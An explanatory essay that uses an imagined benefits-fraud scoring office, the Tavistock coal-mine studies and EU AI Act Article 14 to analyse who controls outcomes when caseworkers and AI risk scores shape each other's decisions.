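# Who controls the outcomes when people and AI systems shape each other's decisions

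## What a coupled human-AI system is, and what it means to control its outcomes

A coupled human-AI system consists of people and an AI system that change each other's behaviour. The AI system's output affects what people decide, and their decisions in turn affect the AI system, most often by becoming data for its next round of training. If a family mistakenly loses its income because of a decision made this way, it can be hard to tell who could have changed the outcome. The official who signed the decision had advice from an AI system, and that advice was based on earlier decisions by officials like her. Other people wrote the software and chose its purpose.

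Researchers disagree about who controls the outcomes, partly because they use "control" to mean several different things. An example makes these meanings easier to tell apart.

### An imaginary benefits office

A hypothetical office pays housing support to 10,000 households, half in the north of a city and half in the south. A model gives every claim a fraud-risk score from 1 to 20. A caseworker looks at the claim and the score, then pays, asks for more documents, or suspends the payment and opens an investigation. The software vendor that built the model retrains it every few months on the caseworkers' decisions and the findings of their investigations. A minister sets a yearly target for savings from reducing fraud and error.

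Real governments run or test arrangements close to this one. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that selects claims for review under Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department says staff will make all the decisions. A month before that report, it stated in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible because reviewing whether a claim is accurate is different from referring it for fraud investigation. The same answer includes a real counterpart to the minister's target, £14.6 billion of gross savings from fraud, error and debt work by the end of 2030–31. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes a real counterpart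 to the vendor, a company that sells a product called Fraud Detect to public agencies for use in areas such as unemployment benefits and child welfare.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, studied a similar score. Child-protection workers saw a number from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years, with no explanation of why it was high or low. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. The workers knew the scale was uneven, yet in their meetings they seem to have discussed only the score.

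### System, coupling and loop

The office is a sociotechnical system, meaning that its results come from people, tools, rules and organisation acting on one another. The term goes back to the Tavistock Institute's studies of British workplaces after the Second World War. In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) use the example of a welfare-fraud algorithm. They argue that whether it treats people fairly depends partly on its design and partly on whether civil servants may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) make a similar point in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* about a system that recommends how to allocate work. The system has a modest influence if staff can question its recommendations, but its influence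 grows, without any change to the software, if the same recommendations become defaults that staff must justify overriding.

Writing on the subject commonly distinguishes three roles. The operator, here the caseworker, uses or supervises the AI system. The deployer, here the office working to the minister's target, is the organisation that puts the system to use. The developer, here the vendor, builds it. Claimants have none of these roles, although the result affects them.

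Coupling is the two-way influence between the score and the caseworkers. When the result of each round becomes an input to the next, the coupling forms a feedback loop. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five kinds of loop by which part of the process the decision feeds back into. In the kind that matters most for the office, the data available to train the model depends on what people decided to look into.

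Suppose that 4 percent of claims are fraudulent in both halves of the city. Last year, acting on an old hunch, caseworkers investigated 500 of the 5,000 northern claims and 250 of the 5,000 southern ones. They found 20 frauds in the north and 10 in the south. The vendor records every uninvestigated claim as honest, so the recorded fraud rate is 0.4 percent in the north and 0.2 percent in the south. The retrained model therefore gives northern claims higher scores, even though the true rates are equal. The two-to-one gap persists indefinitely if the caseworkers now divide their 750 investigations in proportion to the recorded rates, and it widens if they start with the highest-scoring claims and work down.

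Feedback loops can also form through people's records. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports an audit of a child-protection model in which children were almost nine times more likely to receive a high-risk prediction if a family member had passed through the agency. The auditors acknowledge that this may partly reflect real risk, but it also means that one contact with the agency, justified or not, makes another more likely. Loops aren't always harmful, and Pagan and colleagues find that some reduce bias. The office's loop would disappear if the retraining data no longer depended on its decisions. The office could achieve this by investigating a random sample of claims, regardless of their scores, and having the vendor train only on that sample.

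### Influence, authority, blame and control

Something influences a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Suppose a programmer at the vendor makes every score above 14 appear in red, and caseworkers start to investigate more of the claims with red scores. The programmer has influenced thousands of decisions, even though he has no right to make any of them, nobody will blame him for them, and he wasn't trying to bring about any particular outcome.

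Showing people an AI system's output does not necessarily change their decisions, so a claim that it influenced them needs evidence. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on old data and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match it. Transcripts capture only what people say aloud, so they would miss any influence a score had that nobody mentioned.

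Authority is the recognised right to decide. Suppose a team leader must countersign every suspension. She signs ninety in a morning and has never refused one, so each would have gone ahead unchanged without her. When one turns out to be a mistake, the complaint goes to the caseworker. She could refuse to sign, but she has no time to read the files, so she would be refusing at random.

Her position is a familiar one in economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a superior learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and a subordinate does so with probability *e*. A superior who is informed picks the option she prefers. One who is uninformed does best to approve what an informed subordinate proposes, since on average that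 beats choosing blind. The subordinate's proposal therefore goes through unexamined with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, though he has no right to decide anything. If the team leader can study one file in ten, and a proposal based on the score is always waiting for her, then the proposal settles the other nine. She is not being lazy; given what she knows, approving is the sensible thing to do. How badly it serves her depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, the share of her best possible payoff that she still gets when the subordinate has his way. (The analogy has a limit. Their subordinate is a person with interests, and a score has none, so any slant in it comes from the data and from the people who designed and commissioned it.)

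People can be blamed for outcomes over which they had neither influence nor authority. Suppose the office adopts a rule that a score of 19 or 20 automatically suspends payment, but the letter to the claimant still carries a caseworker's name. If a newspaper prints that name, the caseworker may be blamed for the suspension. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019) for this pattern, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system over which she had limited control. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish grants that the operators made things worse, but argues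 that looking only at them misses the designers, managers and regulators who shaped their working conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a practical test for such cases. If the person lacked the authority to halt the action, access to the relevant information, the tools to change the result, or the time to use them, then responsibility was assigned by proximity rather than control.

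Control over outcomes, finally, is the ability to bring about, change or prevent a result in line with one's purposes. For example, a payments clerk might break the rules by holding back every suspension for a week, by which time the claimant's missing payslip has arrived and the caseworker has lifted the suspension. The clerk determines whether the money stops, even though he had no part in the decision to suspend, had no right to make one, and isn't blamed because nobody knows about the delay.

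*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more strictly, as the ability to choose realistic goals that are not certain to be met anyway and then reach them dependably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not win dependably. In its written answer, the UK government says that benefit fraud has fallen to 2.2 percent, from a peak of 3.0 percent in 2021–22, and that this "demonstrates that the Department has strong controls in place". The fall may reflect strong controls, but it is not enough to establish them, because fraud might also have receded from its pandemic peak without the department's efforts. Separating the two explanations requires the kind of comparison that measures of control are meant to provide.

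On this account, control also requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and goals that do not conflict. The invented office could fail at sensing. If it counts the money saved but never the wrongful suspensions, no one there controls the number of wrongful suspensions, however much authority they hold. Chin and colleagues also stress that people can lose control of a result without any AI system gaining it.

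Some theorists would call the search for who controls outcomes misguided. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who hold that social systems reproduce themselves by their own logic, so an outsider can "perturb" them but never command them. The reply is that watching how a system behaves and adjusting the conditions it works under is already a modest form of control, and that without the word it is hard to describe the difference between a minister who can reduce wrongful suspensions and one who cannot. This reply seems right, as long as "control" is not taken to mean direct command.

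### Three scales of coupling

The smallest coupled system is one person with one AI assistant. For example, a caseworker drafts letters with a chatbot, picks up some of its phrases and corrects others, and the chatbot's later drafts reflect her corrections. She can stop using it at any time. But the Oxford Internet Institute's *Evaluating and Enhancing User Control in Human-AI Systems* points out that users often supply data about their preferences without knowing it, which makes it difficult to say how far human agency shapes the result.

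At the scale of an organisation, such as the benefits office, rules and targets also shape decisions. A caseworker who distrusts the score may have to act on it anyway, and her decisions reach the model only after the vendor has pooled them with everyone else's.

The largest scale is a whole population using the same systems. Suppose every benefits office in the country buys the vendor's model, and claimants everywhere ask the same few chatbots how to fill in the form. The forms become more alike, the model loses the information it used to get from careless wording, and the next version relies on something else. No single office could observe or break this loop. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), which also separates these three scales, describes a real case in scientific research, where AI now helps to write papers and to referee them. Researchers who expect an AI referee may write differently,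 and may even choose different projects. At this scale, the right to decide is spread among firms, users and regulators.

Having control at one scale does not give someone control at another. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company sets the routes and each driver controls the driving. The minister may hit her savings target every year, and so control the total, without controlling which households the savings come from. A caseworker may handle each of her own files as she intends while the office's error rate gradually rises. To say who is in control, we therefore have to specify what is being controlled and at which scale.

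### Six answers to who steers the office

One view is that the caseworkers, the score, the rules and the targets control the benefits office together, well or badly, and that no single person or component controls it alone. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) holds that the caseworker is in control if she can understand, reject and alter the model's output, and legal requirements for human oversight rest on the same idea. According to the summary in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), philosophers of "meaningful human control" ask whether suspensions respond to the reasons that people think relevant, and whether they can be traced to somebody who understands the system and its consequences. A fourth view is that the loop of scores, investigations and retraining controls the office and leads to results that nobody chose. Those who focus on ownership and power say the minister and the vendor are in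 control, because they choose the target, the data and the terms on which everyone else works. Chin and colleagues attribute to Kulveit and colleagues the view that people may control the office today but will do so less and less, as AI takes over the work that once let them make their objections count.

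## The view that control belongs to the whole work system

Some of the oldest evidence on who controls a mechanised workplace comes from British coal mines, where researchers from the Tavistock Institute found teams that used the same machines but got very different results depending on how they divided up the work. If the same holds for the benefits office, finding out who controls the suspensions requires studying the arrangement that connects the caseworker and the score, rather than either one alone.

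### What happened at the coal face

Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that in 1949 productivity in Britain's newly nationalised coal industry lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and those who stayed missed about one shift in five. Before mechanisation, small groups had mined short stretches of coal and handled the whole job themselves. Mechanisation opened up a single long wall of coal, the "longwall", and managers gave each man one task on it. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* describes how the men now worked far apart and on different shifts. No group did the whole job any more, so supervisors had to coordinate the work, often by coercion.

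Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published an account of the damage in 1951. According to Grote's (2002) summary, the worst damage was that workers no longer coordinated directly when something went wrong, because they lacked both the skills and the motive. The 1951 paper left out the discovery that had prompted the research. Bamforth had gone back to his old pit in Yorkshire and found that miners in one seam had revived the self-managing group, with better equipment than their predecessors had. The coal board's divisional managers stopped the study, objected to any mention of the seam in print, and said such groups could never work a longwall.

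The researchers later found groups in Durham doing just that. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compared two longwalls that used the same cutting technology in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Each ran a daily cycle over three shifts. Some men undercut and loosened the coal, "fillers" shovelled it onto a conveyor, and "pullers" then moved the conveyor and roof supports forward. On the conventional face, 14 groups each did one task for separate pay. On the "composite" face, the men formed a single group, shared their pay equally, and rotated tasks and shifts under their own system.

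| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Face time spent on work outside the cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late when filling ended | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks run without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% (78% after allowing for poorer haulage) | 95% |

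(Raw output was 3.5 tons per man-shift against 5.3, but the composite face had thicker coal, so the share of potential is the fairer comparison.)

Most of the time lost on the conventional face went to work that one group made for another. Fillers left an average of 11 percent of the coal behind, and the pullers had to shovel it away before they could start. Nobody objected, because the shovelling earned the pullers extra money. On the composite face, a man who left a mess might have to clear it up himself on a later shift, and everyone's earnings depended on finishing the cycle.

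Managers had full formal authority over the conventional face, but it helped them little. Supervisors spent their days haggling over a list of 170 payable items and sending men to whichever face was furthest behind. The undermanager, three ranks above the men at the face, thought it was quite normal and did not notice how much time it was losing. On the composite face, where the price list had seven items, the group itself sped up or reordered its tasks when the cycle fell behind. The manager there, who remarked, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit," supervised less and got more of what he wanted.

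These are only two faces, and Trist and colleagues accept that the best conventional faces probably did better than the worst composite ones. The composite men had also chosen their own teammates and worked under a different pay agreement, so the organisation of tasks may not account for the whole gap. A further comparison helps with both problems. It set the composite face beside a neighbouring one where the men had the same pay agreement and had also chosen their teammates, but mostly kept to one task each. That team consistently extracted 2 to 3 percent less of the available coal. When the work got heavier, its one-day absences doubled, while those of the team with full rotation hardly changed.

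Trist later said that composite working produced 25 percent more output, with half the accidents, sickness and absence. The table's figures of 95 and 78 give a similar gain in output, 22 percent.

### Fitting people and machines together

Fred Emery, one of Trist's collaborators, called the design goal that came out of this work *joint optimisation*. The work needs both machinery, which obeys the laws of nature, and people, who have purposes, so an organisation that perfects only one of them gets a worse result overall. Suppose the vendor makes the fraud score more accurate by using forty pieces of data instead of ten, but caseworkers can then no longer tell a claimant why she is under suspicion. The office may well work less well despite the more accurate score, because claimants can't correct an error that nobody can identify.

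Albert Cherns, a Tavistock associate, distilled the institute's work into a list of design principles in 1976. Under one of them, *minimal critical specification*, designers fix only what is essential and leave the rest to the people doing the job. STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* explains that the aim is to keep options open for future staff and unforeseen events. For instance, the office might require caseworkers to contact a claimant before suspending her payments, without giving them a script.

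Another of Cherns's principles is that people should control variances, the departures from plan that affect the result, "as close as possible to their point of origin", as Psych Safety's *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* puts it. If a payslip is late, the caseworker can phone the employer and settle the matter in ten minutes. If she has to pass the claim to a fraud team, it may sit there for six weeks with the payments stopped. But moving the decision closer to the problem isn't enough by itself. *Socio-technical Design* distinguishes groups that have only the authority to decide from groups that also have the knowledge to use it, and gives a poor information system as one thing that can hold a group back.

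The law of requisite variety, published by the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby in 1956, partly explains why a range of skills near the problem should beat expert supervision from above. If a controller has *R* possible responses to *D* possible disturbances, and no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, then a single outcome can cover at most *R* disturbances, one for each response. So the controller cannot get the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*, and to secure the same good outcome every time, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

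Suppose the model flags honest claims for six reasons: a late payslip, a namesake with a fraud record, an old address, a job that has ended, a child who has moved out, and a typing error. The caseworker's software lets her pay, ask for documents, or suspend. Six divided by three is two, so even if she always makes the best choice, these claimants will get at least two different results, and they cannot all get the right money on time. With three more responses, such as phoning an employer or correcting an address, they could.

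In practice one response often deals with several problems, so the office might manage with fewer than six. It could also remove some of the disturbances, for example by buying better address data. The law gives only a minimum, and even a dozen responses might not help the team leader who countersigns suspensions without reading the files.

The composite miners do well on this account because they worked at an average of 3.6 main tasks each, compared with one on the conventional face. When one job ran into trouble, more people could help. Trist calls this *redundancy of functions*. Each person in such an organisation can do several tasks, whereas a conventional organisation fills simple jobs with replaceable people.

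### People and machines as one unit

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who studied settings such as control rooms and cockpits, began to argue in the 1980s that the operator and the machine should be treated as a single unit that perceives, decides and acts, which they called a *joint cognitive system*. The unit is in control if it can maintain or recover its performance when something disrupts the work. In the benefits office, this view focuses on how well the caseworker and the score together separate honest claims from fraudulent ones, rather than on how well she reads the score.

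This view also raises the problem of where the unit ends. In their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*, Hollnagel and Woods gave a practical rule that the unit includes whatever matters to keeping control and that the unit can effectively manage. The score on the caseworker's screen is inside because it matters and the office can decide how to use it. The vendor's retraining matters just as much, but if the office has no say in it, it is outside, and each new version of the model is another disturbance the office has to cope with. A contract that let the office refuse a new version would move retraining inside the boundary, even if the software stayed the same.

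A study that looks only at an AI tool and its intended users can miss other people who make the system work. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a May 2024 Data & Society brief by Chen and Metcalf, describes a study of Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning tool that helps clinicians at Duke University Hospital catch sepsis early. Its designers had planned around the expertise of physicians, but nurses and technicians ended up doing most of the work of dealing with the tool and interpreting its output. They also had to invent new ways of communicating to fit the tool into the hospital's routines.

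Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* had described what can go wrong inside such a unit. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. Her skills fade because she seldom uses them, yet she has to take over when unusual skill is needed. She is also supposed to monitor a machine that her employer installed because it does the job better than she does. If the machine decides faster or considers more information than she can, she can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

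Suppose the office lets the model approve 9,000 of its 10,000 claims without a caseworker seeing them. Caseworkers then see only the 1,000 strangest, and after a few years the recruits have never handled an ordinary claim. That makes it hard for them to notice when a score is absurd. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this worse. Bainbridge concluded that highly successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest spending on training, but an office that adopted the model to save on staff is unlikely to want to spend that money.

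### Tracing control through the benefits office

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, turned this way of thinking into a method for finding hazards. She starts from the idea that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because nobody has kept the interactions between components within safe limits. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. If feedback is missing or late, a controller can make a reasonable decision based on an inaccurate model.

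An analyst using the method first lists the losses to prevent. For the benefits office, these include a household being unable to pay its rent and public money going to fraudsters. She then names the conditions that could lead to a loss. The main condition that could leave a household unable to pay its rent is that the office has stopped payments on an honest claim.

Next she draws the control structure, which shows who can act on whom and what information comes back. This table summarizes what she might draw, with some invented details added to the office.

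| Who acts | Action | Feedback they get | Missing or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Sets the savings target | Total savings, once a year | How many honest households lost payments |
| Office managers | Set the rules for using the score | Suspensions and backlog | Successful appeals, by score |
| Team leader | Signs or refuses | A form | The file, and how earlier suspensions turned out |
| Caseworker | Pays, asks for documents or suspends | The claim and the score | Appeal results, months later if ever |
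| Vendor | Retrains the model | Decisions and investigation findings | Whether uninvestigated claims were honest |

The analyst then asks how each action could be dangerous. Leveson gives four possibilities, all of which apply to suspending a claim. A caseworker may fail to suspend a fraudulent claim. She may suspend an honest one. She may suspend a claim at the wrong time, such as the day before the deadline for sending in a payslip. Or the suspension may go on too long because nobody has told the payments clerk that the investigation cleared the claimant.

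Finally, the analyst looks for reasons a conscientious caseworker would suspend an honest claim. The caseworker may think a score of 15 out of 20 means that fraud is likely, when it means one chance in eight. Nothing in her work would correct that belief, since she never learns how her suspensions turned out. The vendor also learns about mistakes too late. If appeals take seven months and the vendor retrains the model every three, it will train at least two new versions on a wrongful suspension as if it were a good decision before a successful appeal can correct the record.

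The office could address these problems without making the model more accurate. It could let every suspension lapse after 14 days unless a caseworker renews it, tell caseworkers how their own past suspensions turned out, and put the number of overturned suspensions next to the savings in the minister's annual report.

The method gives no probabilities, so the office can't use it to work out which remedy would help the most households. Another analyst might draw the structure differently, perhaps including landlords or the courts. Feedback may also be missing because someone prefers it that way. For example, a minister with a savings target may not want to publish a count of wrongful suspensions, and an analyst can mark that gap on a diagram without having the power to close it.

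### Versions for AI

In *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, Xu and Gao (2024) try to update these ideas. They argue that the older theory assumed fixed technology inside one organisation, while AI systems change after installation and connect many organisations. They propose "human-centered joint optimization" at four levels: the person with an AI system, the organisation, the wider ecosystem of connected systems, and society. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A benefits office could use AI in a way that works very well for its own caseworkers but causes problems for the local homelessness service.

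Under Xu and Gao's nine design principles, people should lead any collaboration with AI and keep ultimate authority over decisions. Xu and Gao stipulate in advance who should be in charge, whereas in the Tavistock approach, Trist's colleagues inferred from their comparisons which arrangement worked. Xu and Gao acknowledge that social and technical aims may conflict, but their principles include no rule for cases where giving a person the last word makes the joint result worse. They also say the principles still need validation.

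*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) compares eight sociotechnical rules of thumb with guidelines from 18 papers on "human-centred AI", an approach to design that gives priority to human needs and values. Those guidelines often treat transparency as a feature of the software. Herrmann sees it as a job for the whole organisation, so a user who can't follow an explanation on the screen should be able to ask a data analyst, a developer or an expert in the field. Herrmann also sees staying in control as something people do together, which requires training and suitable working practices as well as an override button.

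Herrmann also warns about the "stop button" that many guidelines recommend. Stopping an automated process completely can be dangerous, especially if some of the people involved don't know it has stopped. If the benefits office switched off the score without telling the payments team, the team might mistake a missing score for a low one. Herrmann prefers temporary, limited interventions that people can easily reverse. The advice is sensible, but the evidence behind the rules comes mostly from older technology. An earlier study checked them against 306 problems from 13 cases, and only one of those cases involved AI.

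A third proposal takes up Bainbridge's worry about fading skills. According to *What it takes to control AI by design* (2026), people can stay in control of a system that learns only if they keep learning too. The framework has a stable mode, in which people oversee the system as it runs, and an adaptive mode, in which people and machine learn from each other. Each mode needs its own feedback loop at each level of the organisation, and each loop has to fit the aims and values of the level above. In the benefits office, caseworkers might use one version of the model for three months, then spend a week with the vendor reviewing the claims where their judgement had differed from the score. Caseworkers would learn where they had misjudged claims, and the vendor would learn what was missing from the data.

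The framework's designers report that it performed consistently well on text classification for critical uses, in close agreement with human values. That is encouraging, but sorting texts is an easier case than housing support. People can usually reread a text and agree on the right label, whereas the truth about a suspended claim may take months to emerge, or may never emerge if nobody investigates.

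### Who answers for a wrongful suspension

If the whole office controls the suspensions, a family that has wrongly lost its rent money seems to have nobody in particular to hold accountable, because everyone played a part and can point to someone else. Chen and Metcalf give this objection some support when they complain that technologists have used the word "sociotechnical" to dismiss social problems as not an engineer's responsibility.

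They reply that the wide view, properly understood, "expands the scope of responsibility". A developer can no longer say that its duties ended when it delivered the software, and a legislator can no longer treat the consequences as a technical matter. One of their examples is a 2016 US law that required home-care workers funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and logs their activities. Federal lawmakers wanted to reduce fraud and waste. They said the app should be "minimally burdensome" but gave the states little guidance on how to achieve that. Many workers ended up with a badly designed app that didn't fit their work and made them feel like suspects. On the wide view, responsibility extends beyond the app's vendor to the lawmakers who ordered the monitoring and the states that chose intrusive ways of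 doing it.

This answers the objection that the wide view excuses people, but the family still can't tell from a longer list of responsible parties whom to call. Somebody first has to assign particular duties to particular people. Leveson's method can help, because each row of the table lists someone who acts and what that person would need to know to act well. If the minister's report leaves out wrongful suspensions, the office can make one manager responsible for including them.

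Evidence from the mines suggests that shared control and individual duties can coexist. Deputies, the supervisors nearest the coal, had legal duties to patrol their districts, test for gas and enforce the rules on roof supports. The composite group took over the running of the cycle but not these duties, and Trist and colleagues found that deputies had more time for safety once they no longer had to bargain over pay. So the objection does not defeat the view, but it shows that even a well-coordinated group needs to specify who is accountable for what.

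A work system has only the purposes that people give it, and in the mines the purpose was to produce coal. Herrmann concedes that sociotechnical design has traditionally looked after the people inside the system and paid too little attention to fairness for those outside it. Caseworkers and software could work together well and deal with every variance on the spot while pursuing a savings target that is bad for claimants.

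The composite teams controlled the daily cycle, but other people had the authority to end the arrangement. Trist reports that of 90 work teams set up over ten years in one very large organisation, two remained, partly because of layoffs and partly because support faded when the person who had started a team moved on. In Ahmedabad, where weavers at one Indian textile company had organised themselves with great success, a union leader told Trist that other mill owners did not copy the method because they did not want to share power. British miners kept much of their autonomy through changes in pay and machinery. Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* reports that they finally lost it when management brought in full automation with surveillance systems that made the whole labour process visible.

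## The view that a person with authority to intervene is in control

Managers could end the miners' self-managed teams whenever they chose, even if the miners ran the coal face well. Many lawmakers and companies think control over an AI system should rest on a similar power. In their view, people control the system as long as a particular person monitors it, has the right to stop or overrule it, and can do so in time. They call this *human oversight*. In the benefits office, that person would most obviously be the caseworker, who can pay a claim whatever its score.

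Suppose a software update makes the model misread blank employment dates, and 300 honest claims jump to a score of 20 overnight. Nobody at the vendor foresaw this fault, so the software has no check for it. A caseworker who opens her third identical file that morning can see that something is wrong, and if she has the authority to switch off the score, she can prevent further damage. A competent person can recognise absurd results caused by failures that engineers did not imagine and so could not build automatic safeguards against.

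Oversight also helps claimants contest decisions. A family that has lost its rent money can put its case to a named person who has the power to restore the payments and must give reasons if she refuses. The overseer does not need better judgement than the model on most claims. She may be worth having even if she steps in on only one claim in a hundred, if those are the claims where the model fails badly.

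### From the Moon to the loop

The theory behind this arrangement goes back to the 1960s, when the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied how someone on Earth could operate a robot arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back, so an operator who steers the arm directly has to move it, wait to see what happened, and move it again. They proposed *supervisory control*, in which the operator sends a goal, such as picking up a rock, and leaves the movements to a computer on the Moon. In Sheridan's later account, the supervisor plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result.

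In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in a report on undersea robots. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless she vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs her. At level 8 it informs her only if she asks, at level 9 only if its own program calls for it, and at level 10 it acts without involving her at all.

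The office's score doesn't reach level 4, because it gives a risk and the caseworker decides what to do about it. A rule that automatically suspends every claim scoring 19 or 20, and then tells her, would put those claims at level 7. But a single level can be too coarse to describe a whole system. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An office could fully automate gathering payroll data and still leave every suspension to its staff.

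Discussions of AI policy mostly use a simpler vocabulary. A person *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* lets the system act, watches it, and intervenes if something looks wrong. A person *over the loop* sets the goals and reviews the results from time to time.

The position matters because errors accumulate until somebody notices them. Suppose a fault causes 20 wrongful suspensions each working day. A caseworker who approves each suspension might catch it in the first file. A supervisor who checks the previous day's suspensions every morning would find it after 20 wrongful suspensions, and a manager who reviews the totals once a month would find it after about 400. But the manager is more likely than the others to notice that the office investigates northern claims twice as often as southern ones, because no single file would show it.

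An office that wants to catch both kinds of problem therefore needs people in more than one role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues for at least three layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs in real time, another looks for problems across many cases and can have the system retrained, and a compliance officer enforces the law and any contracts.

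In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, put automation and human control on separate scales, so that a device can have a lot of both. He was disputing the impression, which Sheridan and Verplank's scale can give, that more automation always means less human control. A digital camera sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can change the settings. An airbag is highly automated and appropriately gives the driver no control, since she couldn't react fast enough to use it.

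The vendor could follow the camera's example by having the software show the caseworker which records raised a score and recalculate the score when she corrects an old address. That would add automation and give her more control. Shneiderman is right that there is no strict trade-off between the two, but a better screen can't give the caseworker the quick feedback a photographer gets. He sees at once that a picture is blurred and can take another, while she may not hear about a wrongful suspension for seven months.

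### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, writes this view into law for "high-risk" AI systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs. The table summarises them and applies them to an imagined EU version of the office. (The Act calls the developer the "provider".)

| Clause | What it requires | In the benefits office |
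|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The design, including the interface, must let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Staff need a workable way to question the score |
| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | Someone may treat a high score as proof of fraud |
| 14(3) | Measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider builds them in, identifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both | The vendor adds an override, and the office gives staff time to use it |
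| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand what the system does well and badly, and watch for anomalies | Caseworkers know which types of claim the model often gets wrong |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | Training covers the temptation to follow the score |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | They know that a score of 15 means one chance in eight |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | They can pay a claim that scores 20 |
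| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene or halt the system in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar | They can switch off the scores without interrupting anyone's rent |
| 14(5) | In remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions exist for policing, migration, border control and asylum | Does not apply |

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must in turn assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. An office that put an untrained temp in charge of the override would break this rule even if the vendor's software were perfect.

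Together the two articles require much more than a signature on a form, but they leave much unspecified. Paragraph 4 requires the provider only to enable the overseer to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't set a minimum time per file or a maximum share of errors that she may miss, and on automation bias it requires only that she be able to stay aware of it. A claimant's lawyer would probably do better to rely on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1.

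As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so the earlier date would probably apply to the office's score.

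The Act will cover systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An office that started using its score in 2027 might therefore have until then, but it could have to comply much sooner if the vendor's regular retraining counts as a significant design change.

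### Does the caseworker meet the conditions?

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. A person can take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. Detecting and correcting errors works only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions are effective.

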